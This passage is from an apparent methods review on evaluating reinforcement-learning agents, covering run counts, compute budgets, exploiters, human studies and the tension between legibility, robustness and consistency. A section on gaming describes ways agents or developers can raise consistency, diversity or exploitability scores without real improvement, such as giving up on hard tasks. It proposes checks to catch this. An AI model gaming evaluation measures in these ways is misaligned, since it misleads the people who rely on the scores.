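Adding measures multiplies the computation an evaluation needs, which may already be too much. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers often lack the computing power to rank algorithms rigorously even by return. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic tasks, repeating each pairing of algorithm and task about 334,000 times to establish the true results. They then drew much smaller samples, treated each as a separate study, and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true results.

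One study concludes that a benchmark needs at least 100 runs per algorithm and task before readers can trust its confidence intervals. Influential papers have often used one, three or five, so this would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Even with 100 runs, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, though far fewer were enough when one algorithm was clearly ahead.

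Jordan and colleagues would rather see more small experiments that each answer one question about how an algorithm works. Of 144 experimental papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, 131 compared performance and only 51 included this kind of experiment. As an example, they tested whether methods that encourage exploration improve an agent's policy everywhere or only in the states it often visits. They used a grid of four rooms with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. Because the grid is small, they could compute the best possible value of every state and measure how far each agent was from it.

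Methods that started some episodes in rarely visited states improved the policy over a larger part of the grid. None of the methods came close to the best values everywhere, and measuring only the return from the usual starting point would not have revealed this. The experiment used 100 runs per method, but runs on a small grid take little compute. The experiment doesn't show which method would do best in a large game.

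Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly advise choosing a question that the available computing can answer. They consider five runs almost always too few to support a strong claim, and even 30 can be too few. On one simple task, about 5% of the runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, went very badly. A set of ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, which would make the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is.

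They also recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that will contain a given share of future runs. A confidence interval for the mean keeps shrinking as runs accumulate, but a tolerance interval approaches the actual spread of results. Without assumptions about the distribution, ten runs give only 26% confidence that the range from the worst to the best covers 90% of future runs, and reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs.

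### A minimal protocol for a two-player game

Ten runs are therefore too few for a precise ranking, but they can reveal large differences between runs. The illustrative budget below assumes that a training run takes 50 CPU hours (about the average in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of 7,000 runs), that an exploiter takes as long to train as the agent, and that an episode takes one second.

| Part | Amount of work | CPU hours |
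|---|---|---|
| Train the agent | 10 runs | 500 |
| Compare behaviour between runs | 45 pairs of policies | under 1 |
| Play held-out opponents | 51,200 episodes | 14 |
| Train exploiters | 60 runs | 3,000 |
| Retest the best exploiter for each run | 100,000 episodes | 28 |
| Train agents with other goals | 3 runs | 150 |
| Goal-identification study | 100 people | about £500 in payments |

The computing comes to about 3,700 hours, of which the exploiters take 81%.

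Ten runs give 45 pairs of policies, and comparing two saved policies on recorded states takes very little computing. Because the 45 comparisons depend on only ten runs, they are much weaker evidence than 45 independent comparisons would be.

Each run plays 256 episodes against each of 20 held-out opponents, which gives a win rate against each opponent with a standard error of at most 3 percentage points. The same episodes can supply the trajectories for a Vendi score. The evaluator should compute this score separately for each opponent, because different opponents lead even an agent with a fixed strategy into different states. The table assumes that the opponents already exist. Training all 20 would add 1,000 hours.

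Each run also faces exploiters with six different settings. If 5% of possible settings produce a strong exploiter, six random settings have only a 26% chance of including one. Retesting each chosen exploiter over 10,000 new games removes the luck in picking the best of six, but it can't correct for missing a better setting. If each seat needs its own exploiters, the total doubles to 120.

The goal-identification study follows the Ms. Pac-Man study, with four possible goals. The three extra agents might try to win by the largest margin, lose as few pieces as possible or end the game quickly. Towers and colleagues paid their 100 participants £5 each, or £500 in total, and trained each of their four agents for 10 million steps. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 participants earned $12 an hour plus a 50-cent bonus and took a median of 21 minutes, for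 a total of roughly $330. Neither total includes the researchers' time, which probably costs more.

If 100 people answer four questions each, they give 400 answers, or 40 per run across ten runs. The standard error for each run is then up to 8 percentage points. Testing only one or two runs, with more answers for each, would be more useful, but the result would apply only to those runs.

Which part is most expensive depends on the game. The exploiters cost more than the participants' payments once a training run costs more than about £8. But training an exploiter may take much less computing than training its target. The first cyclic adversary took about 10% of the computing used to train KataGo. At that rate, the 60 exploiters would need 300 hours, less than the agent's own training.

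Jordan and colleagues recommend 100 runs, which would require 600 exploiters, and the training alone would take 35,000 hours. Comparing two algorithms would roughly double that.

### What to cut first

A developer who will release one trained policy needs to evaluate only that policy, not the algorithm that trained it. One training run, six exploiters, 5,120 games against held-out opponents and the goal-identification study would take about 500 hours. The developer would not know from these results how a retrained version would behave.

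If the question is about the algorithm, the best way to reduce training is to train exploiters against three randomly chosen runs instead of all ten. This removes 42 training runs, more than half of the budget. The evaluator can still report any weakness found, but can no longer say how much exploitability varies between runs or how exploitable the worst run is.

Leaving out the exploiters saves the most computing, but evaluators could then report only that the agent did well against 20 named opponents. They could not claim that it is hard to exploit, because KataGo also had an excellent record against ordinary opponents and still lost to exploiters trained against it.

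The goal-identification study is the first thing to drop if nobody will need to work with or supervise the agent. Without the study, the evaluator can't claim that people understand the agent, though a goal-inference program could still show that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to identify its goal. Cutting the held-out opponents from 20 to 10 makes little sense because it saves only seven hours.

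### When do the measures really conflict?

Suppose an attacker runs towards one of two gates and a defender has to choose which to block. If the approach reveals nothing, the defender blocks the correct gate half the time. If a more legible approach raises the defender's belief in the correct gate to 0.75 before it chooses, the attacker's success rate falls from 50% to 25%. Legibility conflicts with robustness here because teammates and opponents see the same movement. The conflict disappears if the attacker can signal privately to its teammates, or if people need an explanation only after the match.

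In other cases the conflict comes from the test. A person can learn the uniform rock-paper-scissors policy from one sentence, and knowing it gives an opponent no advantage. But if people were tested on predicting the next move, they would be right only a third of the time, and the policy would look hard to understand. Asking them for the probability of each move would solve the problem.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, measures consistency by drawing two actions from the policy in the same situation and averaging how much they differ. According to the notes, robust decisions can benefit from randomness, which this measure counts as inconsistency. For example, the uniform player's two moves differ two-thirds of the time. Ten training runs that all learned the uniform policy would still have a divergence of zero, because divergence compares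 probabilities instead of single moves.

Consistency between runs also doesn't necessarily remove variety. Suppose a game offers two equally good and completely different openings. If all ten runs use each opening half the time, they agree perfectly and each has a Vendi score of 2. If five runs always use one opening and five always use the other, each run scores 1, but the pooled games still score 2. Reporting both the within-run and pooled scores distinguishes these cases. Consistency and variety do conflict when a developer wants the runs themselves to differ, for example to build a varied set of training partners.

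Playing safely can also mean giving up gains against weak opponents, as the uniform player does. This trade-off matters only if the agent will meet both weak opponents and ones that can adapt. Greenberg, the best of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, seemed to avoid it, but its exploitability score counted only weaknesses that the other programs exploited.

Kohler and colleagues found that simple policies sacrifice more performance on some tasks than on others. Their simple policies failed on the submarine game Seaquest, perhaps because small policies can't play it well or because the large network was hard to imitate. Training small policies directly on the reward would help to distinguish these explanations.

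### How each measure can be gamed

A measure that is useful for diagnosis can become unreliable once developers train or select agents to score well on it. For each measure, the table lists an easy way to raise the score without improving the property being measured, and a check that would detect this.

| Measure | How to score well without improving | What to report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between runs | Always output the same fixed policy | Return |
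| Diversity | Fail in many different ways | Success rate, and a second description of behaviour |
| Results against held-out opponents | Train against those opponents | Results against opponents from another source |
| Low exploitability | Use few or badly tuned exploiters | The same exploiters' results against an agent with a known weakness |
| Legibility | Exaggerate movements to suit one model of the observer | Accuracy of human observers |
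| Predictability of the next action | Repeat one action | Return |

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, found that an algorithm can meet a diversity objective in an unhelpful way. They tested DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart, on a simulated one-legged robot. In the original experiments, an episode ended when the robot fell, and DIAYN learned a variety of movements. In another common version of the task, the episode continues after a fall. This change alone led the robot to move immediately into a different fixed pose for each skill and stay there. A diversity score based on final poses would be high even though the robot had not learned to hop.

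Some formulas reward failure directly. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of its outcomes as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04, and one that always fails scores 1. Giving up on every difficult task would therefore raise the score. Their robustness scores divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while one that stays at 40% scores 1. Accuracy has to appear next to both. They warn that agents could come to score well while the underlying failures remain, and that even a truly reliable agent may reliably pursue the wrong goal.

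Exploitability has a less obvious weakness. A developer could lower the measured value by selecting agents that exploiters learn to beat only slowly, for instance because their games are long and the results noisy. An opponent that trained for longer might still beat these agents easily. This is harder to do, though not impossible, if someone other than the developer chooses the exploiters and keeps their settings private.

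### A profile or a single score?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 for return, 0.1 for robustness and 0.8 for legibility, while agent B scores 0.6 on all three. Both average 0.6, but only B meets a minimum of 0.5 on each. Different weights could put either agent ahead without any new evidence about them.

Averages hide rare disasters in particular, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement. But their safety score is also an average. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. An operator would need to see how often each kind of violation occurs.

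Minimum requirements can be combined with a weighted sum. *AgentOmnia* (2026) evaluates reward models, which score agents' behaviour during training, using a weighted sum of five scores. It also requires each score to exceed a minimum, so that a strong result can't hide a critical failure. A weighted sum is reasonable when a program has to compare thousands of candidates automatically, or when the financial cost of failing on each property is known. For example, if a lost game costs £2 and a misunderstanding with a colleague costs £10, adding the expected costs is better than comparing profiles by eye.

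The more properties an evaluation sets minimum requirements for, the more likely it is to reject an acceptable agent. If such an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 74% chance of passing all six. An evaluator can reduce these mistakes by repeating narrowly failed tests with new games or new participants, but should then repeat narrowly passed tests too, because repeating only the failures also gives unacceptable agents a second chance to pass.
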